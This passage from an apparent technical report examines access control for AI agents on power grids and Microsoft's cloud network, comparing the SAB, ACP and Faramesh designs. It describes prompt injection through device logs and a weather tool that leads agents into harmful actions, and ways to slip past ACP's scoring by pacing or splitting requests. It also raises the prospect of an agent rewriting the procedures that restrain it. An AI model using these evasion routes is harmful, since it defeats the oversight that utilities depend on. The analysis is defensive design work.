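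The design reduces the computation needed for frequent reports by authenticating each one with a shared-key code and signing only batches. A suppressed report can go unnoticed until the next batch, which could take almost 13 seconds with five controllers each reporting every second and 64 reports to a batch. The controller also adds a second code under a key that only it knows, and publishes that key after the batch is signed so that outsiders can verify which device sent the report. This restores some of what was lost when GOOSE stopped using signatures, but the verification comes too late for a trip command.

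Most commercial PLCs are harder to measure than OpenPLC, because their software is proprietary and manufacturers may not allow access to it. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an alternative that compares a controller's behaviour with a model of how it should behave. This needs no access to the software, but it would miss malware that has not yet acted. Surminski's doctoral dissertation presents DMA'n'Play, an add-on device that reads a controller's memory directly, so the main processor can keep working. It suits controllers that cannot pause, if their hardware allows the device to connect.

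### Which commands can wait for a check

Where a check belongs depends on more than the message deadline, because a gateway will sometimes refuse a legitimate command and somebody then has to notice and correct the mistake. Checking each command is safe only if the check and the correction can both be completed before damage occurs. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the gateway needs half a second, and a dispatcher needs five minutes to spot a wrong refusal and open the breaker manually. The check meets that condition. If voltage is climbing towards a level at which power plants disconnect, five minutes may be far too long.

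The table applies this test. Its message deadlines come from the presentation on real-time traffic, while the examples and recommended checks are judgements.

| Task | Time available | Where to put the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tripping a breaker after a short circuit, or blocking another relay's trip | 3 ms | In the local devices, with no agent involved |
| Fast automatic functions, such as interlocks between switches | 10–20 ms | In fixed local rules |
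| Slower automatic functions, such as disconnecting customers when frequency falls | About 100 ms | Approval in advance, with a local device acting |
| Opening an overloaded line | 500 ms for the command, minutes until damage | On each command, at a nearby gateway |
| Switching plans, new relay settings and software updates | Minutes to days | Full review, with fresh attestation and a test against a grid model |

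A nearby gateway can verify a certificate and look up a policy well within 500 ms, using the stored measurement on which the agent's credential is based. A test against the current state of the grid is practical only if the model is small or the gateway is allowed to take longer than an operator's command usually takes.

An agent can have some influence over tasks that are too fast for it if its plans are approved in advance. For example, every few minutes it could list the districts to disconnect if the frequency drops, and the gateway could check that the list leaves out hospitals and matches the present load. The relays would store the approved list and act on their own frequency readings. The same method would suit the reactors that hold voltage down. The agent would propose the thresholds, and a local controller would do the switching.

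Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered approvals because the permission may have changed since. Grid conditions change too, so each approval needs an expiry time and a safe fallback, such as the last settings that engineers chose themselves. With that fallback, the relays use an older plan instead of none if the agent or the gateway fails.

Short-circuit protection has to be isolated from the agent more strictly. Barring the agent from sending trip commands isn't enough, because GOOSE also carries blocking messages that prevent a relay from tripping. An agent on the substation network with the group key could send one. It could also disable a relay days before a fault by raising its trip current. A utility that wants local protection no agent can block should therefore keep agents off that network, withhold the key, and configure the relay to reject any remote setting outside limits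 that an engineer has fixed on site.

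## Microsoft's access control for agents in its cloud network

Microsoft uses more than 20 AI agents to work on faults in the network that connects its cloud data centres, and its engineers have measured how often the agents' access-control check wrongly refuses a request. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes the agents, which use language models to diagnose problems in routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. A companion paper describes the check and reports eight months of results. These results are more relevant to a utility's AI agents than most of the older evidence because they come from AI agents on a live network. They are weak evidence about agents that control equipment, because the check barred the agents from making most changes to the network.

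### Three sources of permission

Each request combines a token that a person has delegated to the agent, the agent's own identity, and the execution context, meaning the circumstances in which the agent is running. The check allows an operation only if all three allow it:

effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ context's permissions

The symbol ∩ (intersection) keeps only what the sets have in common. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a router in a western data centre is losing data, and the context is limited to an incident there. With some invented permissions, the check would decide as follows:

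| Operation | Engineer | Agent | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the western router's error counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read an eastern router's error counts | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Restart the western router directly | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Start an approved restart workflow for the western router | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Start an approved workflow for the western firewall | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

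The engineer in this example has no authority over firewalls. If the system checked only the agent's permissions, she could have the agent change the firewall for her. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for running agents on cloud servers, recommends preventing it with a token that names both the user and the agent.

The person's permissions limit the agent much less when that person is a senior engineer who is allowed to do almost anything. Most of the restriction then has to come from the agent's own permissions and the context.

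Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* shows how its general sign-in service, Entra, can combine a person's identity with an agent's. The engineer signs in to an application, which passes her token to the agent's parent application. The parent proves its identity and obtains a second token that names the agent. The agent then presents both tokens to Entra, which checks that they belong together and issues a third token for the service the agent is trying to use. The third token lists the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor, so a log can record both.

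The token shows which agent account made the request, but it does not by itself provide an attested identity because it contains no measurement of the agent's code, instructions or model.

### From the whole platform to one parameter

The check in the cloud network has five levels of permission, each narrower than the last. The broadest governs access to the whole operations platform, and the narrowest limits individual parameters, the values an agent supplies with a request. Parameters matter because the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. A rule might allow a request to restart one router but refuse a request to restart 50. A firewall that filters by port, as the North American grid rule requires, cannot tell those two requests apart.

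The teams that maintain the tools write the rules for them, so a team can correct its own rule without waiting for a central security office. The average time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 days. This shortens the wait for an agent that lacks a permission it should have, but 0.8 days is about 19 hours, which is still far too long during an outage.

Local ownership also has a weakness, which is that each team's rule can be right while the combination is dangerous. The team that maintains a restart tool knows which restarts are safe, but it may not know that another team's tool is about to take the backup router out of service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example in which a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each of which may buy one, and the user ends up with two, a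 problem that checking each agent separately would not reveal.

They recommend that an agent reserve part of a shared limit before it acts, and that the system check and reserve in a single step. On a network, an agent would reserve the right to take down one router of a redundant pair, and a second agent's request would then fail. If the system checked first and reserved later, both agents could pass the check before either had a reservation.

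Because every check must pass, the order cannot change the answer as long as conditions stay the same. It does affect the speed of the decision and how current the information is. A sensible order for a request like the engineer's is:

1. Verify the tokens of the person and the agent, because the later rules depend on who they are.
2. Establish the context and work out which permissions all three share.
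3. Go through the five levels from the broadest to the narrowest, and stop at the first refusal.
4. Test the action against the present state of the network, as close as possible to the moment it takes effect.

According to Malik, the last step is to estimate the "blast radius", meaning how many services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong. The system checks whether other equipment could carry the traffic and whether another operation already under way would make the damage worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and refers it to a person.

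### How a read-only agent gets a router repaired

The agents can read a great deal but cannot change devices in most of the infrastructure. For repairs, the platform has more than 60 deterministic playbooks. These are workflows whose steps engineers have fixed and approved in advance, so the same inputs always produce the same response.

In the example of the western router, the agent first asks to read the error counts. The check allows this, and the agent finds that one component keeps failing. The agent cannot send the restart command itself, so it selects the approved restart workflow and supplies the router's name. The check then determines whether the engineer, the agent and the context all allow that workflow on that router.

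If they do, the workflow moves traffic to another router, saves the current settings, restarts the faulty router, and tests it before moving the traffic back. The agent can read the error counts again to see whether the repair worked. If the test fails, the workflow restores the saved settings and calls an engineer. These steps are invented, but the system Malik describes includes saved settings, tests after a repair and automatic reversal.

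This arrangement makes a default-deny list for AI agents much easier to write, because a team can review 60 workflows and test each one. The model is still used to read many logs and work out what is wrong, which it does well.

A read-only agent can still cause a change by choosing a workflow, a target and a time. If text planted in a device's log leads the agent to classify a healthy router as faulty, it can request a valid restart at the busiest hour. The workflow therefore needs independent evidence of the fault, ideally from a measurement the agent cannot influence. Without this evidence, the decision to make the repair is left to the model, even though engineers approved the steps.

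The handover creates another opportunity for a confused deputy, because the workflow has write access that the agent lacks. Zhou and Zhang describe how a restriction can get lost at such a point. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, but the system turns this permission into a credential for sending any mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and cannot enforce the original limits. In the router example, approval to restart one device must not become a credential that restarts any device. The simplest protection is to bind the approval to the router's name and the incident, and have the workflow reject anything else.

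The workflows also have to stay fixed. Malik describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, an agent only suggests actions, and at the fourth, it carries out approved kinds of repair on its own. An agent moves up after sustained good results and drops back automatically if it fails too often. At the highest level, it can refine its own operating procedures. If those procedures include the workflows it calls, the agent would be writing the list meant to restrain it. A utility that copied this design would do better to let agents propose workflow changes and leave approval to engineers.

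### No unauthorized writes in eight months

During the eight months, the system recorded no unauthorized writes. It detected 47 attempts at privilege escalation (gaining more permission than the agent had) and blocked them all.

A rough calculation assumes that the 47 attempts were independent and that each had the same probability *p* of succeeding. The probability that all 47 would fail is then (1 − *p*)⁴⁷, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is therefore consistent with a true success rate from zero to about 6 percent.

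Both assumptions are doubtful. If one agent tried the same forbidden operation 20 times, those 20 refusals are little more evidence than one. An attacker would also learn from each refusal and change methods. More seriously, the 47 attempts are only the ones the system detected. An escalation that succeeded because the check misclassified it as legitimate might not have been counted.

The calculation leaves out permitted operations, such as an agent reading an error count with the right permission, because they don't test the defence. Including every operation the agents performed would make the upper limit on the failure rate far too low.

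The absence of unauthorized writes also depends on how the rules define them. If a rule is too permissive, the check admits a harmful change and the log records it as authorized. Malik reports that fewer than 5 percent of automatic repairs were unnecessary and that none of these affected customers. Starting such a repair is an error by the agent, but the check works correctly in admitting it because the agent has permission. A network with no unauthorized writes can therefore still undergo wrong repairs that the rules permit.

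Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour observed. Microsoft could list every workflow and target that the check would allow each agent. Pairing 20 agents with 60 workflows gives 1,200 combinations before counting devices or parameters, so software would have to compile most of the list. The list could reveal a dangerous permission that no agent had used in eight months.

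For a grid operator, the ban on most writes is the largest limitation of the evidence. The record suggests a strict check can limit agents to reading and approved workflows. It provides little evidence about an agent that must choose and send its own breaker commands, because Microsoft's agents were mostly not allowed to do anything comparable.

### Delay and false denials

The check took 3.2 milliseconds (ms) on average, and 99 percent of decisions took no more than 8.1 ms. This is too slow for a substation's trip command, which has a total deadline of about 3 ms. But 8.1 ms is less than 2 percent of the 500 ms allowed for an operator's command. Checking permission at each of 20 steps in a workflow would take about 64 ms in total, which is trivial for a repair that takes minutes.

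The rate of false denials was 0.3 percent. At the 450 operations a day given in the paper's table, that would be about 1.35 false denials a day, or some 320 over the eight months. The abstract, however, mentions thousands of operations daily. At 2,000 a day, there would be six false denials a day and more than 1,400 in total. The two figures may count different things, such as agents' requests in one case and all workflow steps in the other, but the paper does not explain the difference.

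The average rate also doesn't measure the consequences of wrong refusals. Most may have delayed a diagnosis by a few minutes, but one during a serious outage could matter more than the other 300 together. To assess the consequences, a utility would need to record, for each wrong refusal, what the agent was trying to do, how long the correction took and what happened to the equipment in the meantime.

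The rate could also be too low, because a refusal is counted only if someone recognizes it as wrong, and an agent may try another route or give up. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents under strict security restrictions and found that success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167 percent. The agents tended to run out of time or produce wrong solutions instead of stopping early. Those restrictions blocked far more than 0.3 percent of useful actions, so the size of the loss doesn't apply to Microsoft's network, but the same behaviour there would make wrong refusals harder to find.

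A low rate of wrong refusals per operation can also interrupt a noticeable share of repairs. Suppose a repair has 20 steps, the system checks each one, and each check has an independent 0.3 percent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that all 20 steps are allowed is 0.997²⁰, or about 94 percent, so about one repair in 17 would be interrupted. In practice wrong refusals probably cluster, because a missing rule blocks the same repair every time. Most repairs would then be unaffected, but a few would be impossible until somebody corrected the rule.

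Refusing an agent permission halfway through a workflow can be worse than refusing it at the start, because it may leave a router with its traffic moved away and its settings half changed. The system should therefore check all of a workflow's permissions before the first step and keep them in force until the last step is done. It would still need to test the network's state during the workflow, and the workflow would need a safe way to stop if a test failed.

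### When nobody is logged in

The access-control paper acknowledges as a weakness that the person who delegates authority to an agent must have an active session. If an alarm starts the agent at 3 a.m. and no engineer is logged in, there is no delegated token, so the set of delegated permissions is empty. The agent's permissions are the intersection of that set with others, so it has none, even for an approved repair.

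An engineer who is logged in for ten hours each weekday covers 50 of the week's 168 hours, or about 30 percent. The uncovered hours matter somewhat less for cloud services than their number implies. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outage records, found that failures were more common on weekdays than at weekends, and more common in the afternoon on the US West Coast. It suggests that one reason is that companies release new software when their engineers are at work. On a power grid, storms and equipment faults can happen at any hour.

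The weakness is hard to reconcile with Malik's account of the same operation, in which agents resolve more than 90 percent of well-understood incidents without human intervention and cut repair times from hours to minutes. An on-call engineer might keep a session open while the agents work without further approval, the repairs might run under the fixed workflows' own authority, or the two papers might describe different stages of the deployment. It matters which explanation is correct, because waiting for an engineer to wake up and log in could take more time than the automation saves.

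Microsoft's sign-in system does not require the person to stay at the keyboard. Microsoft's *On-behalf-of flows with MSAL.NET* explains how a long-running program can keep a refresh token, a stored credential that obtains new access tokens after the old ones expire. Refresh tokens last 90 days by default in most applications. Requiring an active session in the cloud network is therefore a design choice. It is an understandable one, because a refresh token could let an agent act at night in the name of an engineer who was asleep and knew nothing about the incident. A stolen refresh token could also give an intruder weeks of access. Refresh tokens can also fail at a bad moment, because Entra sometimes requires the person to sign in again before it will issue another token.

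Microsoft made a different choice for Azure SRE Agent, which customers use to diagnose and repair their own cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent tries its own permissions first and asks for a person's only if its own are insufficient. It starts with no access to a customer's resources. The customer then chooses between a "Reader" level, which mostly allows diagnosis, and a "Privileged" one, which lets the agent take approved actions directly.

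In the cloud network, an agent cannot take an action if the person lacks permission for it, even if the agent has permission itself. Azure SRE Agent works in almost the opposite way, since an administrator's permission can let it do something it could not do alone. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent tells the administrator which command failed and, if she agrees, repeats it with her credentials. In a longer investigation, the agent can reuse that permission until the task ends, but not for other tasks.

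A Privileged agent can restart a service overnight with no administrator present, if the customer has approved that kind of action. A Reader agent can diagnose the problem but must then wait for an administrator. The risk of the Privileged level is that anyone who misdirects the agent can use its standing permissions at any time.

Microsoft's general guidance for developers also allows both patterns. It recommends delegated access when a signed-in user asks an agent to do something, and the agent's own identity when it runs a background job overnight.

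Grid control centres normally have operators on duty all night, which gives a utility an advantage over a company whose engineers go home. One of these operators could provide the active session, with a handover at each shift change. But if an operator's session automatically supports everything the agents do, the log will link hundreds of actions to someone who never considered them.

Staff may also work around the rule. An engineer who expects a call at night can leave a session open on an unattended computer, so a valid token will be available for the check whenever an agent needs one. The log would then record human authority for actions that no human supervised, and an intruder who reached that computer could use the same session.

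A safer arrangement would give the agent standing permissions at night only to read data and run a few approved workflows that are easy to reverse. Anything more drastic would still need a person's token. The approved workflows could include moving traffic away from a failing router or, on a grid, switching in a reactor when a local voltage measurement confirms that it is needed. Engineers would have to choose these workflows in advance and test them with nobody logged in, because a permission that works during the day may depend on a logged-in user's session without anyone noticing.

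## Three research designs that check every agent action

Microsoft controlled its network agents mostly by not letting them change equipment directly. A utility that wants an agent to send its own breaker commands needs a way to check each command separately. Three designs attempt this. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) requires a signed certificate for each action. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) raises an agent's risk score as its requests accumulate. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) converts each request to a standard form before deciding on it.

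The tests of all three designs ran on ordinary computers rather than grid equipment, and mostly used scripted requests instead of a language model. The results therefore show more about how the checks behave than about how AI agents do.

### A certificate for one action

In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary (SAB), the agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose an action, and a separate program called the broker carries it out. If an agent wanted to open breaker 4, the request would go through five steps:

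1. A compiler turns the request into a contract that names the breaker, the conditions before and after the action, and the way to undo it.
2. A collector gathers evidence, such as alarms and line loadings, and computes a hash of it.
3. A scorer estimates how much harm the action could do and assigns it a level from 0 to 5.
4. The admission check, which He and Yu call the airlock, collects the approvals required at that level and signs a certificate.
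5. The broker verifies the certificate, checks that conditions have not changed, and sends the command.

The harm score is a weighted sum of five terms: how much the action affects, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. A reversible local action at level 2 only has to satisfy written policy rules. Level 3 also requires votes from validators, separate programs that each examine the contract and the evidence. Level 4, which includes firewall changes, adds signatures from human operators. Agents may never take level 5 actions, such as deleting audit logs. Opening a breaker that supplies a town would probably belong in level 4.

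The certificate contains the contract, the hash of the evidence, the approvals, the policy version, a validity window and the one identity under which the broker may act. A short-lived identity credential such as SPIRE's lets an agent make any number of requests until it expires, but an SAB certificate covers a single contract. Each approval is also tied to the evidence, so if a dispatcher approves opening breaker 4 while the parallel line is in service, nobody can attach that signature to a later request made when the line is out for repair.

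He and Yu's list of broker checks doesn't include whether somebody has already used the certificate. An intruder who copied one might therefore be able to reuse it before it expires, unless the first use had changed conditions enough for the broker to refuse. Fernandez's design avoids this with a single-use execution token.

Just before acting, the broker makes two checks that matter especially on a grid. It compares the certificate's revocation number with the current one. Staff who discover a compromised key or a faulty validator can raise the current number, which cancels every unused certificate issued under the old one. The broker also compares present conditions with the evidence used to approve the action.

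Suppose a dispatcher takes five minutes to approve the request, and meanwhile the flow on the parallel line rises from 60 to 95 megawatts (MW). The broker should refuse, because opening breaker 4 would now overload that line. But grid flows change constantly, so the policy has to allow some change in flow while a request waits. A tolerance of 50 MW would let this dangerous command through, but with a tolerance of 1 MW the broker would refuse almost every command that had waited for a person.

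### The prototype's 2,500 attempts

He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 contracts for cloud infrastructure, software deployment and data handling. Three engineers labelled the correct decision and approval path for each contract. The prototype processed the set five times on one workstation, making 2,500 admission attempts. It simulated the systems the actions would have changed.

| Measure | Result |
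|---|---|
| Median delay with policy rules only | 1.84 ms |
| Delay with validator votes | 185 ms median, 380 ms at the 95th percentile |
| Median time for the broker to verify a certificate | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a new revocation number to reach the brokers | 12.4 ms at the 95th percentile |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4 percent |
| Agreement with the engineers on the approval path | 96.8 percent |
| Reduction in human approvals | 68.2 percent |

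Even with validator votes, most decisions would fit within the 500 ms allowed for an operator's command. Human signatures would take much longer. The broker's 0.15 ms covers checking the signature and the revocation number but not the comparison with present conditions. On a grid, that comparison depends on readings from the field, and a control centre that polls its substations once a minute may have readings almost a minute old.

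If the 0.4 percent refers to all attempts, the prototype made ten unsafe admissions. Because it processed the same contracts five times, these could be the same two contracts admitted in every run. The 96.8 percent agreement means it misrouted about 16 of the 500 contracts. He and Yu don't report how many of these were risky actions that got too little scrutiny and how many were safe ones that had to wait for a person.

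They also don't report a rate of false denials, although they could have computed it from the engineers' labels. For a grid operator, this is the most important missing number, because a check can reach a very low rate of unsafe admissions by refusing nearly everything.

He and Yu warn that a series of approved steps can add up to a serious failure. An agent might open a firewall, widen a permission, undo a software update and export the logs, each for a plausible reason. But all five terms of their score describe a single contract, and none reflects the agent's earlier actions.

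### Requests that are valid one at a time

Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol (ACP) makes the agent's history part of the decision. If a rule permits one small payment, a check that examines each request separately will also permit the five-hundredth. ACP therefore keeps a record of each agent's requests and gives every new one a risk score, capped at 100:

score = action + resource + context + history + anomaly

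Reading data counts 0 points and making a payment 35. A sensitive resource adds 15 points and a restricted one 45. A request outside working hours adds 15, and a recent denial can add 20. The anomaly term depends on three counts:

- 20 points if the agent has made more than 10 requests of the same kind in the past minute
- 15 points if it has made at least 3 requests of the same kind in the past five minutes
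- 15 points if ACP has denied it at least 3 times in the past 24 hours

Requests are of the same kind if they have the same agent, action and resource. At the standard setting, ACP approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies any that score higher. Three denials within ten minutes start a five-minute cooldown, during which ACP refuses all the agent's requests.

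Fernandez compared ACP with an otherwise identical check without memory. One simulated agent made 500 payment requests, each worth 35 points. The check without memory approved all 500. ACP approved 2, sent 8 to a person, denied 3 and refused the other 487 during the cooldown. All 500 requests had the same timestamp, so the test represents the most concentrated burst possible.

A smaller test used a real language model, DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. Fernandez planted instructions in the results of a weather tool that told the model to transfer money to an attacker. The model followed the instructions twice, and ACP denied both transfers. ACP then denied a legitimate transfer of $50, because it scores the type of action and resource but not the amount or recipient. This third, false denial started a cooldown that locked the agent out. Fernandez notes that a real deployment could put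 an ordinary savings account in a lower-risk class, and the request would then go to a person.

### Twenty feeders in an emergency

Emergency switching can look much like the burst that ACP is designed to stop. Suppose a line carries 300 MW but can safely carry only 200. An agent asks to disconnect 20 feeders (the local lines that supply customers), each carrying 5 MW. It sends one request every two seconds, and the utility has registered all the feeders as one resource.

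Fernandez gives no score for opening a breaker. This example assumes 20 points, the default for unlisted actions in the protocol's formal model, plus 15 for a sensitive resource. ACP normally scores a request before adding it to the count, which gives these results:

| Request | Earlier requests counted | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0–2 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Approved |
| 4–11 | 3–10 | 35 + 15 = 50 | Sent to a person |
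| 12–14 | 11–13 | 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 | Denied |
| 15–20 | Not counted | Not scored | Refused during the cooldown |

The agent disconnects only 15 MW by itself, which leaves 285 MW on the line. If a dispatcher quickly approves all eight requests in the second row, the flow falls to 245 MW, still 45 MW too high. For the next five minutes the agent can't do anything more, and if its readings also pass through ACP, it can't see whether the line is cooling.

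The effects outlast the cooldown. For the next 24 hours, the three denials add 15 points to every request, so each feeder needs a person's approval. If the utility also uses the 20 points for a recent denial, the score is 70 and ACP denies the request. If the emergency had happened at night, the points for working outside normal hours would have sent even the first request to a person.

An intruder who waited 101 seconds between requests would do better. ACP would never count more than two earlier requests in five minutes, so every request would score 35, and the intruder could disconnect all 20 feeders in about 32 minutes without being refused.

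The utility could instead register every feeder as a separate resource. All 20 emergency requests would then pass, but so would an attack that disconnected each feeder once. Fernandez's tests show the same weakness. Ten identical payment requests led to three denials and a cooldown, but ten that each named a slightly different account led to neither. ACP also keeps a separate count for each agent, so a group of agents can do more before ACP intervenes. In a test with stricter limits, each agent got two approvals, so five agents got ten.

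An earlier version of ACP counted all of an agent's requests together, so 11 harmless readings raised the score of an unrelated payment from 50 to 70. This would have been a serious fault on a grid, where an agent that reads measurements every few seconds would have kept raising the scores of its other requests. Version 3.0 of the scoring rules fixes this by counting each kind of request separately, but denials and cooldowns still apply to the whole agent.

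Fernandez reports a false-denial rate of zero for 20 requests scored under five sets of thresholds. The test counted a denial as false only if the default settings had approved the same request, so it could not detect mistakes in the default settings. None of the requests resembled an emergency.

For critical infrastructure, Fernandez recommends an autonomy setting that denies every request to operate equipment. This is cautious, but it limits the agent to giving advice. Elsewhere, Fernandez suggests adding the repeat penalty after one earlier request, which in the example would reduce the agent's automatic disconnections from three to one.

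Submitting the 20 disconnections as one plan would be better, but ACP's score would not be enough to judge it, because a plan to disconnect 20 feeders could score the same as a plan to disconnect one.

### Identity systems and policy engines

Fatmi argues that identity systems cannot authorize actions at the moment they take effect. Such a system decides who may use a capability and issues a credential, but it doesn't check each action after that. An agent with the right to open breaker 4 can open it at any time, even when that would black out a town. Fatmi concludes that every action must pass a boundary where the decision depends on the action, the policy and the current state of the system.

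This is a fair criticism of systems such as SPIRE, which only establish identity. It is weaker against policy engines, which are programs that apply written rules to a structured description of a request. One widely used engine is Open Policy Agent (OPA), which despite its name is not an autonomous agent. A utility can give OPA the breaker's name, the time and the flow on the parallel line, and write a rule that refuses a request to open the breaker when the parallel line could not carry the extra load. Fatmi describes Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, as fast and analysable but limited to static users, actions and resources. This understates what Cedar can do, because a Cedar request can also include context such as the time or a measurement.

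Fernandez's tests support the case for policy engines. OPA by itself approved ten identical requests in a row because it had no record of the earlier ones. When the calling program supplied a running count, OPA refused requests once the count reached the limit. He and Yu use OPA in their prototype to apply the policy rules.

But a policy engine does not control the equipment. In introducing its own Agent Control Specification, Microsoft describes OPA and Cedar as mature but notes that they have no built-in way to determine when they should be consulted, what information to collect or how to enforce their decisions. If an agent can reach a breaker without going through OPA, the rules have no effect. Fatmi is therefore right that a utility needs a boundary no command can bypass, but an existing policy engine could make the decisions there.

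Keeping the count outside the engine also means two requests arriving together could both pass before either is counted. Like Zhou and Zhang, Fernandez avoids this by making the decision and updating the record in a single step, which requires a database that doesn't let the two requests overlap.

Faramesh's main contribution is its standard form for agent requests. An agent might write "open breaker 4" in one request and use the device's inventory number in the next. Faramesh is designed to translate both into the same record and compute a hash of it. The program that operates the equipment acts only if it receives a signed approval for that hash. On a grid, this depends on a complete list of the names for every device, because a default-deny policy would refuse a legitimate command that used a missing name.

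Fatmi measured the design on one Apple M1 computer with simulated tools such as email, billing and databases. With 256 policies, a decision took 2.24 ms at the median and 9.61 ms at the 95th percentile. In 10,000 trials, differently worded versions of the same request always produced the same hash. When 64 processes submitted a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice.

Running an action only once is right for a refund but could be wrong for a breaker. If breaker 4 sticks and the agent repeats the command, Faramesh might treat the second attempt as a duplicate and return the old decision without acting. The standard form would need to mark a deliberate retry, for example with a new request number.

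Fatmi's figures on bypassing the boundary don't quite agree. In the test of bypass methods, every attempt failed, including 10,000 direct calls to a tool. Yet Fatmi also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation and defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid approval. By that definition, 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately faulty requests, which suggests that the figure includes attempts that Faramesh blocked. Whether those attempts ran or were blocked matters because one unapproved breaker command could cause a blackout.

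### Missing evidence and an unreachable checker

All three designs refuse at least their riskier actions when the check cannot be completed, but they differ in how they treat missing information.

| Design | If evidence is missing | If part of the check is unreachable | Tested | Specified but not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAB | Refuses new requests in the affected area | Refuses level 3 and 4 actions if the broker cannot get current revocation data | Delays, unsafe admissions and approval paths, with simulated targets | Loss of the network and emergency procedures |
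| ACP | May give a lower score | Treats an approval as never issued if it cannot record it | Scoring, cooldowns, attacks and a slow database | Loss of the database |
| Faramesh | Denies or defers | Denies or defers | Speed, duplicates, bypass attempts and 200 timeouts or forced stops, all refused or deferred | Use with real external systems |

In SAB, He and Yu require the broker to refuse level 3 and 4 actions when it has no current revocation data, but they set no such rule for reversible local actions. Without that data, a grid utility could therefore still let an agent switch in a reactor while blocking it from disconnecting a town.

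Other parts of SAB would fit a grid badly. He and Yu list an active severe outage among the reasons to cancel certificates and suspend agents' authority in the affected area. This keeps an agent from making a cloud company's outage worse, but a utility most needs switching during a severe outage, to restore power. A storm that causes an outage may also cut off the measurements that SAB requires as evidence. Refusing actions for either reason can prolong an outage or even cause one. He and Yu would still route emergency actions through SAB, with narrower permissions and shorter-lived certificates, because a full bypass would lose the record of who did what and why.

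In ACP, by contrast, missing evidence makes approval more likely, because each warning sign adds points to a request's score. A request to operate a restricted device might score 65 (20 for the operation and 45 for the "restricted" label) and go to a person. If a fault in the data feed removed the label, the score would be 20 and ACP would approve the request.

Fernandez tested an extreme version of this. A filter replaced 20 varied requests with harmless-looking ones, and the share that ACP escalated or denied fell from 70 percent to zero. ACP scored correctly but didn't receive the information it needed. Fernandez proposes a monitor that raises an alarm if ACP escalates or denies less than a tenth of recent requests. On a grid, that alarm would also sound when an agent had behaved well for a while. A safer rule would treat a missing label as "restricted".

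A utility using any of these designs would need to find out how often its rules refuse legitimate commands. Faramesh has a shadow mode that records decisions without enforcing them, and both SAB and Faramesh can apply a new policy to stored requests. A utility could convert the switching log from its last major storm into requests, run them through the proposed policy and count the refusals. People sent the commands in such a log, and an agent might choose different ones, but the test would reveal missing permissions before an emergency.

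### Testing a command against a model of the grid

The feeder example shows why counting requests is a poor way to judge switching. Whether the twentieth disconnection is harmful depends on the state of the grid, which a power-flow model can estimate. TwinGridShield, a research design surveyed in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, uses such a model.

The usual simplification, called DC power flow, calculates the power on each line as

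flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends of the line, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage. The line's reactance, x, is its opposition to changes in current. The model finds the angles that balance supply and demand at every substation. To test a command, the gateway removes the line from the model, solves the equations again and compares every flow with its limit.

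Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect two substations and carry 60 MW each, or 180 MW in total. If an agent opens one line, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within the limit. If it then opens another, the last line has to carry all 180 MW.

Each breaker opening looks safe when tested against the original conditions, so a gateway that approved both before updating its model would cause an overload. ACP's counter would not help, because two requests are too few to raise the score. The gateway's model has to include every approved command, even one that the breaker has not yet carried out. The model then accounts for the agent's earlier actions through their effect on the grid, without needing to count them.

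Operators normally also want the grid to survive the unexpected loss of any one line. A gateway that enforced this would refuse even the first opening, because a fault on either remaining line would put 180 MW on the other. Refusing is usually right, but if the line the agent wants to open is sagging towards a burning tree, it could be more dangerous than running for a while without that protection.

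Checking line limits alone would not stop an intruder from blacking out a whole district, because opening a feeder usually reduces the flow on the lines that supply it. The gateway also has to check whether the disconnection is necessary. In the feeder example, the line is 100 MW over its limit, so the gateway could approve 20 disconnections of 5 MW each and reject the next. If the line were carrying only 150 MW, which is within its limit, the gateway would reject the first. An intruder could still get around this rule by falsifying the reading to show an overload, so the gateway would need a second measurement from a separate source.

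SAB's airlock could include the flows calculated by such a model in the evidence, and the broker could repeat the calculation just before it acts. This would also remove the need to choose a tolerance for changed conditions, because the broker would test whether the action was still safe instead of whether the readings had moved.

DC power flow ignores voltage, so the gateway cannot use it to check a request to switch in a reactor. That check requires a fuller AC model, which is solved by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. When a grid is close to collapse, the calculation may find no solution. A gateway that refused every command whose effects it could not calculate would then block the agent when the grid most needed corrective action. Engineers could prepare a short list of actions to allow in that case, such as switching in a reactor when two local instruments both show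 that the voltage is too high.

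## When the admission check itself fails: Kubernetes and grid control centres

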